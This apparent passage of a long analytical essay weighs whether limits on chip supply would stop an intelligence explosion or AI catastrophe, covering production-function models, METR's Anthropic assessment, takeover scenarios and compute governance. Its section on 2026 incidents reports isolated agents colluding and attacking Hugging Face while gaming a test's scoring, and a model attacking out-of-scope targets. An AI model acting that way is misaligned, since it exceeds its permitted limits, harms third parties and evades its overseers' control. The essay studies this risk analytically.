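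### How far researchers can replace chips

Economists describe the trade-off between researchers and chips with a production function:

Y = (aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ)^(1/r)

Y is research output, the pace at which methods improve. K is the compute available for research, L is research labour, human or AI, and a is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how much output depends on compute. The exponent r determines how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). When σ is close to 0, researchers and chips are useful only in fixed proportions. When σ is above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

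If today's K, L and Y all equal 1 and K stays fixed, an elasticity σ below 1 limits the speed Y that unlimited labour can reach. In that case r is negative, so Lʳ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and Y approaches a maximum of a^(1/r). With a = 0.5, the maximum is 2 when σ is 0.5 (r = −1) and 16 when σ is 0.8 (r = −0.25).

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
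|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no maximum |

A modest difference in σ therefore separates a brief acceleration from something close to an explosion. Even when σ is 0.8, a thousand times as much labour raises the pace of progress to only about half the maximum. The maximum limits the speed of progress but not how far it can go. A year of research at 16 times the old pace would achieve 16 years' worth.

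The results also depend heavily on a, and 0.5 is only a convenient choice. If a were 0.1, the maximum speedup would be 10-fold with an elasticity of 0.5 and 10,000-fold with an elasticity of 0.8. AI companies' compute has grown much faster than their research staff, so labour may now be the scarcer input, in which case a would be below 0.5. If chips are already the main constraint, a is higher and the maximum is lower. At a = 0.9 and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour would raise the speed by only 11 percent.

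In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson counts compute bottlenecks among the strongest objections to an explosion. He shared the analysis as a rough note, with less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. Someone who expects an explosion can answer that the formula treats AI as simply adding researchers of the same kind. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments or stop failing ones early, which would have the same effect as adding compute.

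AI systems that do research also run on chips, so with a fixed stock, every GPU that runs one is unavailable for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two benefits of better technology, which lets the same chips do more research work and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. By design, the model excludes shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it cannot show whether such shortages would prevent an intelligence explosion.

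### Estimates from past research

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu made the first empirical estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, for frontier AI research. Their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion. In the alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is close to 0, so extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute.

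How compute is measured can make a large difference. Suppose a laboratory gets a hundred times more compute per researcher while its largest training runs also grow a hundredfold. Each researcher then has a hundred times more FLOP to work with, but can run no more experiments at the scale of the largest training run than before. FLOP is the right measure if small experiments teach researchers what they need to know about large models, but the number of full-scale experiments is the right one if important ideas work only at full scale. Whitfill and Wu also warn that they had limited data, particularly on research compute and wages, so neither estimate deserves much confidence by itself.

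*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed for the same reason. It also considers whether ideas become too hard to find. That depends on the return to research, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Ho and Whitfill estimate it at between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If research progress depends only on labour, any value above 1 makes it accelerate, because each gain in efficiency lets the same chips do more research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 11 percent less time than the one before if the return is 1.2, and about 28 percent less if it is 1.9.

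A need for experiments could be enough to reverse this. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In the production function with σ = 1 and a = 0.45, doubling labour while compute stays fixed makes research about 1.46 times as fast. Progress then keeps accelerating only if the return to research is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Only the top of Ho and Whitfill's range is that high. This comparison assumes that their estimates describe labour and compute growing together, and that better algorithms do not reduce the compute experiments need. If that compute falls as fast as algorithms improve, the threshold drops to 1.

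*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes how better algorithms affect later algorithmic progress, both directly and by producing more capable AI that can do more of the research. The second effect weakens if the laboratory runs short of people for tasks AI cannot do, or of compute to run experiments or the AI researchers. A shortage of training compute could also hold back capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback is not yet strong enough for runaway growth but is getting stronger.

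### Measurements inside a laboratory

The best evidence about current research comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data and interview its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

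METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but considers that number very uncertain. The researchers it interviewed use AI mainly as an assistant and, to a lesser extent, for fully autonomous work.

METR acknowledges that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. An earlier estimate that excluded the newest of these models was 1.7 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that takes METR's findings very seriously, concedes that the results from released models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace.

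Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That concern is sensible, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement as a result.

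METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This counts only weakly against McGrew, because METR has little confidence in the finding and changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. The finding also concerns a company whose spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, so it provides very little evidence about what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

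Employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup can differ from the company's. In a May 2026 review, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. A compute bottleneck could explain part of the gap. With a = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, twelve times as much labour makes research only 1.85 times as fast. But exaggerated answers would produce the same gap, and the polls can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

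Counting code has a similar problem. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers how to interpret Anthropic's figures when engineers do more than code. If they spend half their time coding and half on other work that each piece of code requires, even instant coding could only double their useful output. If they produce much more than twice as much code, either the other work was not a strict bottleneck or some of the extra code is worth less. Kwa says some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

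The most direct challenge to METR's 80 percent concerns research compute, which is separate from the compute used in the final training run. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Counting that increase lowers AI's own share of the acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, if labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. AI's share would then be 55 percent of METR's 80 percent, or 44 percent.

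Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, similarly points out that laboratories now use far more inference compute, which AI assistants run on, than in METR's baseline period. The essay uses "weak recursion" for a technology that helps people make better versions of itself, as railways did by carrying the materials for more railways, and "strong recursion" for one that plans and builds its successor on its own. The author sees plenty of evidence for weak recursion in AI and almost none for strong recursion. Both criticisms support the moderate sceptics' view that acceleration so far has depended on more chips as well as better AI, but they don't show how much of the acceleration would have happened without the extra chips.

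### What a slower takeoff changes

Cannell regards a sudden explosion as the most obviously dangerous kind because people would get only one attempt and could not learn from failures. If each generation takes months, developers can find a fault in one model and correct it before building the next. This works only if the fault appears before the model is powerful enough to do irreparable harm, and if someone is willing to delay the next model.

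Even a moderate acceleration shortens the time available for checks. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, and over roughly the same period Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models, according to The Indian Express. In 11 weeks, a company makes 22 weeks' worth of progress at twice the old pace, and more than three years' worth at 16 times that pace. An evaluator who needs 11 weeks can keep up with a new generation of models every year, but can keep up with one every month only if developers wait for the result.

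People can also disagree about whether a warning has arrived. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Hyperdimensional reports that several months later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. By then its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang disagreed.

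Forecasters who expect a slower takeoff may still take a fast one seriously. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who worked with Ho to estimate the limits of conventional chips. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he still gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. They agreed that either probability is high enough to require a plan.

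## Whether catastrophe depends on more hardware

Step 5 of the hardware argument moves from "strong AI is unlikely" to "catastrophe is unlikely". This inference holds only if every serious route to catastrophe needs more computing power than people already have, and the routes differ greatly in how much they need.

### What risk researchers argue

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom lists the advantages a digital mind would have over a brain. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs about two billion cycles. Signals also travel faster in a computer, and a computer can be far larger than a brain. Because a digital mind is software, people could edit it and copy it as quickly as any other file, whereas a human expert takes decades to train. They could also give every copy the same goal. None of these advantages requires better chips than those of 2014.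 But they matter only once somebody has a program that thinks about as well as a person, so they leave premise 1 open.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that developers adjust an AI's parameters until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, so it may end up with goals they did not intend. Evolution similarly selected people for having children, yet people invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with almost any such goal would take resources that people need to live. They expect it to win the resulting conflict even though they can't predict how, just as one can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. Their argument depends on whether such a system will exist and whether developers can control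 its goals, and in making it they hardly mention how many chips the system would need.

Two surveys of scepticism about AI risk come closer to the hardware argument. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than 30 objections, none specifically about hardware. The nearest is "Too Far", which holds that superintelligence is so distant that safety work would waste effort. Yampolskiy replies that safety methods may take even longer to develop, and that superintelligence could arrive early. In the later survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compare waiting to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. They also quote an answer to people who liken AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It says that, since companies are already spending heavily to make AI more capable, a closer comparison would be moving humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe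 there.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks slow chips will delay strong AI and concludes that safety work can wait. It doesn't settle how much of that work to do now. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compares early safety research to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. They answer that AI already affects the world and that researchers have published a lot of safety work. The first point is sound, but the published work may not apply to later systems.

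Elsewhere, the surveys dismiss arguments instead of answering them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention the claim that evolution performed an amount of computation that people would struggle to replicate, but reply only that a long wait is no excuse for inaction. To answer the claim, they would have had to compare that amount with what AI needs. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, says that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of steps, so one failure would prevent the disaster. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this incorrect because AI already does harm, but present harms do not show that every step will happen. A better answer is that several chains could lead to disaster, and a missing step in one does not block the others.

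Yampolskiy also sorts sceptics by who they are, with categories that include non-experts, AI researchers who do not specialise in safety, people who have not read the literature, and people whose income depends on AI. He compares the last group to tobacco companies. Such motives are a reason to check a claim carefully, but an engineer's employer does not determine whether her figures for memory bandwidth are correct. Some sceptics likewise judge the warnings by who promotes them. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the real objection to the warnings concerns their framing, not their probabilities, and that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. The industry's influence may explain why the warnings get so much attention, but it is not evidence that they are false.

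### A misaligned superintelligence

The hardware argument is strongest against the route to catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human survival. Nobody knows how much computing power such a system would need. If AI systems could keep finding better methods on a fixed stock of chips, it might need no new hardware.

The requirement could also be very high. Suppose methods stop improving and each new level of ability takes ten times as much training compute as the last, as Cannell assumed. Two levels above Grok 4 would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's estimates for 2030. Four levels would take 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is more than its highest estimate for power and equal to its highest for chip manufacturing. If superintelligence takes that much compute, hardware limits could delay it for a long time.

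Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AI to pursue the goals people intend, expects it much sooner. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown. If developers go as fast as they can, he puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent. On that timetable, the only new hardware would be what companies install in the next few months, and a halt in chip progress in 2028 would come too late to help. But his forecast requires software to improve extremely quickly, and the evidence on compute bottlenecks is too mixed to show that it will.

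### Many copies of a human-level system

A developer that has trained a human-level system can run a large number of copies on the same chips. A model performs about two operations per token for each of its active parameters, the ones it uses for that token. If a cluster can devote R FLOP/s to running copies of a model with N active parameters, each writing v tokens a second, then

copies = R / (2 × N × v)

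A cluster that delivers 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, enough for Grok 4's training run, performs about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That takes roughly 145,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. Running a model uses chips less efficiently than training it. If the cluster achieves only a tenth of its training throughput, it performs 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s to write 10 tokens a second, roughly three times as fast as people talk, so the cluster could run about 1.4 million copies. Because the copies can work around the clock, together they could put in as many hours as about six million full-time workers.

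Memory limits might reduce this number. The calculation puts ten copies on each GPU, or 80 on an older eight-GPU server with about 640 gigabytes of fast memory. Storing 200 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes 200 gigabytes, which leaves 5.5 gigabytes per copy for the record of its work so far. A copy working on a long project might need several times as much, and many models must also store parameters that they use only for some tokens. Even so, the cluster could probably run a few hundred thousand copies.

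The result depends far more on how much computing power one copy of a strong AI needs. The table applies the same assumptions to the earlier estimates for the brain. The last column uses the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed around the start of 2026.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for one copy | Copies on the training cluster | Copies on all the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 200 billion active parameters | 4 × 10¹² | 1.4 million | 150 million |
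| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 5,800 | 600,000 |
| Dettmers | 1.1 × 10²¹ | None | None |

On Dettmers's estimate, all the AI chips in the world would run only about half a copy. Someone who accepts his figure has good reason to dismiss this route for now. But language models already do a lot of cognitive work at speeds close to those in the first row, and it is still an open question whether models of that size can become strong AI.

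There would be so many copies because machines learn so inefficiently. The compute in the example's training run could run one copy for about four million years, whereas a person needs about thirty years to learn a profession. Suppose instead that a machine could learn as much from thirty years of running as a person does, and that a cluster provided that much computing in 100 days. At a tenth of its throughput, the cluster could run only about eleven copies, however much computing each one needed. The wasted training compute that sceptics stress is therefore also a reason to expect many copies if training succeeds.

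*A Country of Geniuses* (Hagens, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. Under the table's most favourable assumptions, running 50 million copies would take about five million H100-equivalents, a third of the world's stock at the start of 2026. That is far more than one developer had, but it requires no new kind of chip.

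A million copies of a model may achieve much less than a million times what one copy can. Naam, who earlier used complexity theory to argue that AI would be limited, published an essay in October 2026 on the diminishing returns of parallel AI research. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Some armies and companies have more than a million members and have not taken over the world. However, their members can refuse orders or warn outsiders, which copies with a shared goal might not do.

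### Misuse

Misuse needs the least hardware. A person who obtains a capable model's parameters does not need a large data centre, because one copy fits on the eight-GPU server that can hold 80. Existing models would remain available even if developers never trained a bigger one, and nobody can reliably recall parameters once a company has published them.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* shows that people can accept this danger while rejecting most of the others. The article questions attempts to estimate the probability of AI doom, or "p(doom)", and the idea that AI is about to act on motives of its own, but it points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Yampolskiy considers deliberately malicious AI the strongest argument against the sceptics, because fixing accidental faults does not stop someone who wants to cause harm.

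He overstates the point by treating it as nearly undeniable. A malicious person still needs a model that makes mass killing much easier than it already is. A biological attack would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a computer can supply only some of the skill. These obstacles make misuse less likely, but they don't depend on how much faster chips can get.

### Gradual loss of control

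People could also lose control without an attack, by coming to depend on AI they cannot shut down, as in Takahashi's ecosystem scenario. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November against accepting a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He was talking about superintelligence, but weaker systems could also take over many decisions if companies and governments found them cheaper than staff.

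This route needs enough chips to run AI throughout the economy. Under the table's most favourable assumptions, the 150 million copies could work as many hours as about 630 million full-time employees, a bit less than a fifth of the world's workforce. If models of that size can do the work, then the capacity to run AI on a large scale largely exists. A halt in chip production would slow AI's spread through the economy but barely affect misuse.

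The commentator Prakash Narayanan argues that competition will prevent disaster. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, he expects AI to start improving itself within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at zero. He reasons that somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single AI can take control of the future. That is a reasonable objection to the idea of one system seizing power overnight, but it does not apply to gradual loss of control, which could happen because every company pays for AI to keep up with its rivals.

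### Attacks on existing hardware in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

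In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) deny that these agents went rogue. They call the attack reward hacking, in which a system performs a task in a way its designers did not intend. They hold OpenAI fully responsible because it trained the models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. They are right that the attack does not show human-like intentions, but a company that loses data to an attack suffers the same loss whether or not the attacker intended anything.

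Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found similar behaviour in simulations. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off for the test. The comparable figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent.

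These cases show that AI on existing chips can coordinate, break into real systems and exceed its instructions. They are very weak evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction. Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, and the agents did not have to make a weapon, run a factory or keep power while people tried to stop them.

### Factories, materials and time

Some sceptics accept that superintelligence is possible but think the physical world would slow it down. One is Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction author who always assumed that machines could surpass people. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, he complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and a few vague paragraphs to the killing. His main example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone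 in 2030, once it has built enough machinery to do without them. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the passage in which it infects almost everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed, triggers these with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the survivors.

Kaveh objects that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that secretly preparing a synchronised global attack would be logistically impossible. He also rejects the comparison with chess, where the stronger player can be counted on to win, because intelligence cannot remove physical obstacles in the real world. This objection bears directly on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since a chess champion who had to wait months for each piece to arrive might well lose.

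His objection is stronger against the date of 2030 than against the scenario as a whole. In *AI 2027*, the AI doesn't have to build everything in secret, because people help build its factories, expecting to profit from them. A catastrophe also doesn't have to kill everyone or leave a working machine economy behind. An epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would need far less preparation, and so might a war.

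George Hotz reaches a similar conclusion from his experience with manufacturing at his company, comma, which sells a product about as complicated as a mobile phone. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he describes suppliers who send the wrong part, devices that fail after 20 minutes and chips that warp in the oven. Greater intelligence doesn't shorten the three weeks a boat takes to arrive from China, and a factory takes three months to make a chip. He thinks intelligence is the bottleneck for only a few things, so he expects no sudden takeoff.

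The three months it takes to make a chip delay output but don't limit how many chips a factory can make. A factory has wafers at every stage of the process at once, so it finishes chips every day. If each generation of chips took three months and helped to double production, output would still grow sixteenfold in a year. This is only an illustration, because new factories take longer than three months to build. Hotz is right that a superintelligence could not skip these steps, which makes a takeover within days through new factories very hard to believe. A takeover after several years of building would remain possible.

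In November, Hotz was much gloomier in *My Empire of Dirt* (geohot, 2026). He still doubted that AI would end humanity, but he expected that an attempt to use it to dominate the world would cause a third world war, because takeoff would be too slow to prevent one. Such a war could easily cause mass death. On this view, slow factories do not protect people from catastrophe and may give rival countries time to fight.

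Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, ask the question about factories without siding with the sceptics. Their essay appeared in an Epoch AI newsletter but represents only their own views. They find it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it can do all AI research, but they doubt that anyone knows much about the next step, from very capable AI to technologies such as molecular machines or new biological weapons. They want researchers to choose a specific technology, state what the AI can do and how many copies there are, and then estimate how long the technology would take to develop.

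They know of only one public example, a study by Damon Binder of energy production after strong AI. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in weeks. At four weeks per doubling, capacity would grow a thousandfold in 40 weeks. This counts against the idea that physical growth must be slow, but Binder assumes the robots already exist, and someone would have to build them first. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* treats this as a separate stage, distinguishing AGI from an AI that could achieve a century of technological progress in a year if it controlled laboratories and factories.

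Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that dependence on people would restrain a superintelligence. AI needs electricity, cooling, chips, technicians and long supply chains, so an AI that destroyed them would destroy itself. This gives a far-sighted AI good reason not to attack until robots can do the maintenance, which is why the attack in *AI 2027* comes so late. Dependence on people offers little protection from a system that pursues a narrow goal without foresight, and the article describes incomplete systems of that kind as more worrying.

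An AI without robots could still act through people. In *Is AI optimism just hope and handwaving*, Jha (2025) found the "brain in a box" objection highly credible until about 2028 but not in the longer term. Jha compares such an AI to a mob boss who orders killings from prison. However, a mob boss depends on loyal followers outside, and investigators often catch them.

Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that the main limit is knowledge rather than manufacturing. They say that nobody can give a precise plan for reaching AGI, that any of several kinds of research could become a bottleneck, and that there is no evidence AI will solve the problem by itself. They conclude that any rational estimate of p(doom) should be vanishingly small. These premises support uncertainty, but not a probability close to zero. Engineers have often built things without fully understanding why they worked, and they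 built programs that play Go better than any person without knowing how to play that well themselves. The argument also assumes that catastrophe requires AGI, but the misuse of less capable AI could cause one too.

### What confidence in the hardware argument is worth

A simple calculation shows how much the hardware argument could reduce someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose that, leaving the argument aside, she gives strong AI a 60 percent chance and gives catastrophe a 10 percent chance if strong AI arrives. The risk through strong AI is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percent. She then becomes 80 percent confident in a decisive version of the hardware argument, one that would make strong AI impossible if it were sound. Only the remaining 20 percent leaves room for strong AI, so the risk falls to

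0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.2 percent

That is a large reduction, but a 1.2 percent chance of catastrophe is still about one in 83. To lower her estimate to 0.1 percent, she would have to be more than 98 percent confident in the argument. If her original 60 percent already accounted for doubts about hardware, multiplying by 0.2 counts those doubts twice.

The calculation also leaves out catastrophes that do not need strong AI. If these have a 1 percent chance of happening when strong AI does not arrive, the hardware argument lowers her total estimate from 6.4 percent to about 2.1 percent. It cuts the risk through strong AI by four-fifths but slightly raises the other risk, because it makes a world without strong AI more likely.

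Kaveh's objections would instead reduce the 10 percent chance of catastrophe given strong AI. Someone who was 80 percent confident in a decisive version of each argument, and treated the two as independent, would reduce the original 6 percent to 0.24 percent. The arguments may not be independent, though, since one mistaken belief about how fast industry can grow could undermine both.

Published estimates of the starting risk vary widely. Wennerberg quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggests a chance of about 20 percent that AI will kill people, enslave them or otherwise disrupt ordinary life within a single year. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study of forecasters and other experts that put the chance of extinction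 through AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2.1 percent. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the lower figures are probably closer to the truth but takes the spread as a sign that nobody knows. If the starting risk is 0.38 percent, 80 percent confidence in the hardware argument leaves a risk of less than 0.1 percent, so whether the remaining risk is alarming depends mostly on the starting estimate.

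### Scarce chips and control

Hardware limits could also reduce the danger by making AI easier to govern. A training run like the one in the copies example takes about 145,000 H100s and 250 megawatts. A government can find a site that large from its electricity supply, its construction or the sales records of a few chip companies. If training took only a few dozen ordinary computers, inspectors would have almost nothing to look for.

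Yudkowsky and Soares propose a much stricter control, an international ban on unmonitored clusters with more computing power than eight of the best GPUs of 2024. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from Faster, Please!, describes a less restrictive plan from *AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Hotz fears that such an agreement would let the state confiscate people's GPUs, as Franklin Roosevelt's government took privately held gold. Tight controls would reduce individual freedom, and a lower threshold would affect more ordinary users.

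Better algorithms steadily weaken any limit on the number of chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 145,000 H100s for 100 days today will need only about 600 H100s for 100 days in five years. The table shows when a cluster just under each legal limit could first do the same training in 100 days, at the lowest and highest estimates of algorithmic progress.

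| Largest unmonitored cluster | Threefold improvement a year | Sixtyfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 2.4 years | 8 months |
| 8 H100s | 8.9 years | 2.4 years |

Sixtyfold progress is unlikely to last, and slower improvement in chips would give regulators more time. But stagnant chips would also be a problem, because old GPUs hidden from inspectors would stay as useful as new ones. A limit on hardware therefore gives regulators more time if governments also slow the spread of better methods. Christiano wants developers to pause progress in frontier algorithms until their security and safety methods are ready.

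Christiano also worries that a dangerous model could be stolen, and he thinks the leading laboratories' security is too weak to prevent it. Limits on large clusters make it harder to train such a model and to run a million copies of it, but a thief who steals the trained parameters needs only enough chips to run one copy.

The size of data centres makes them easy to attack as well as inspect. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* cites *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang warn that a state seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage by its rivals, including attacks on data centres. The threat of sabotage might persuade governments to agree on limits, but actual sabotage could start the kind of war that Hotz expects.
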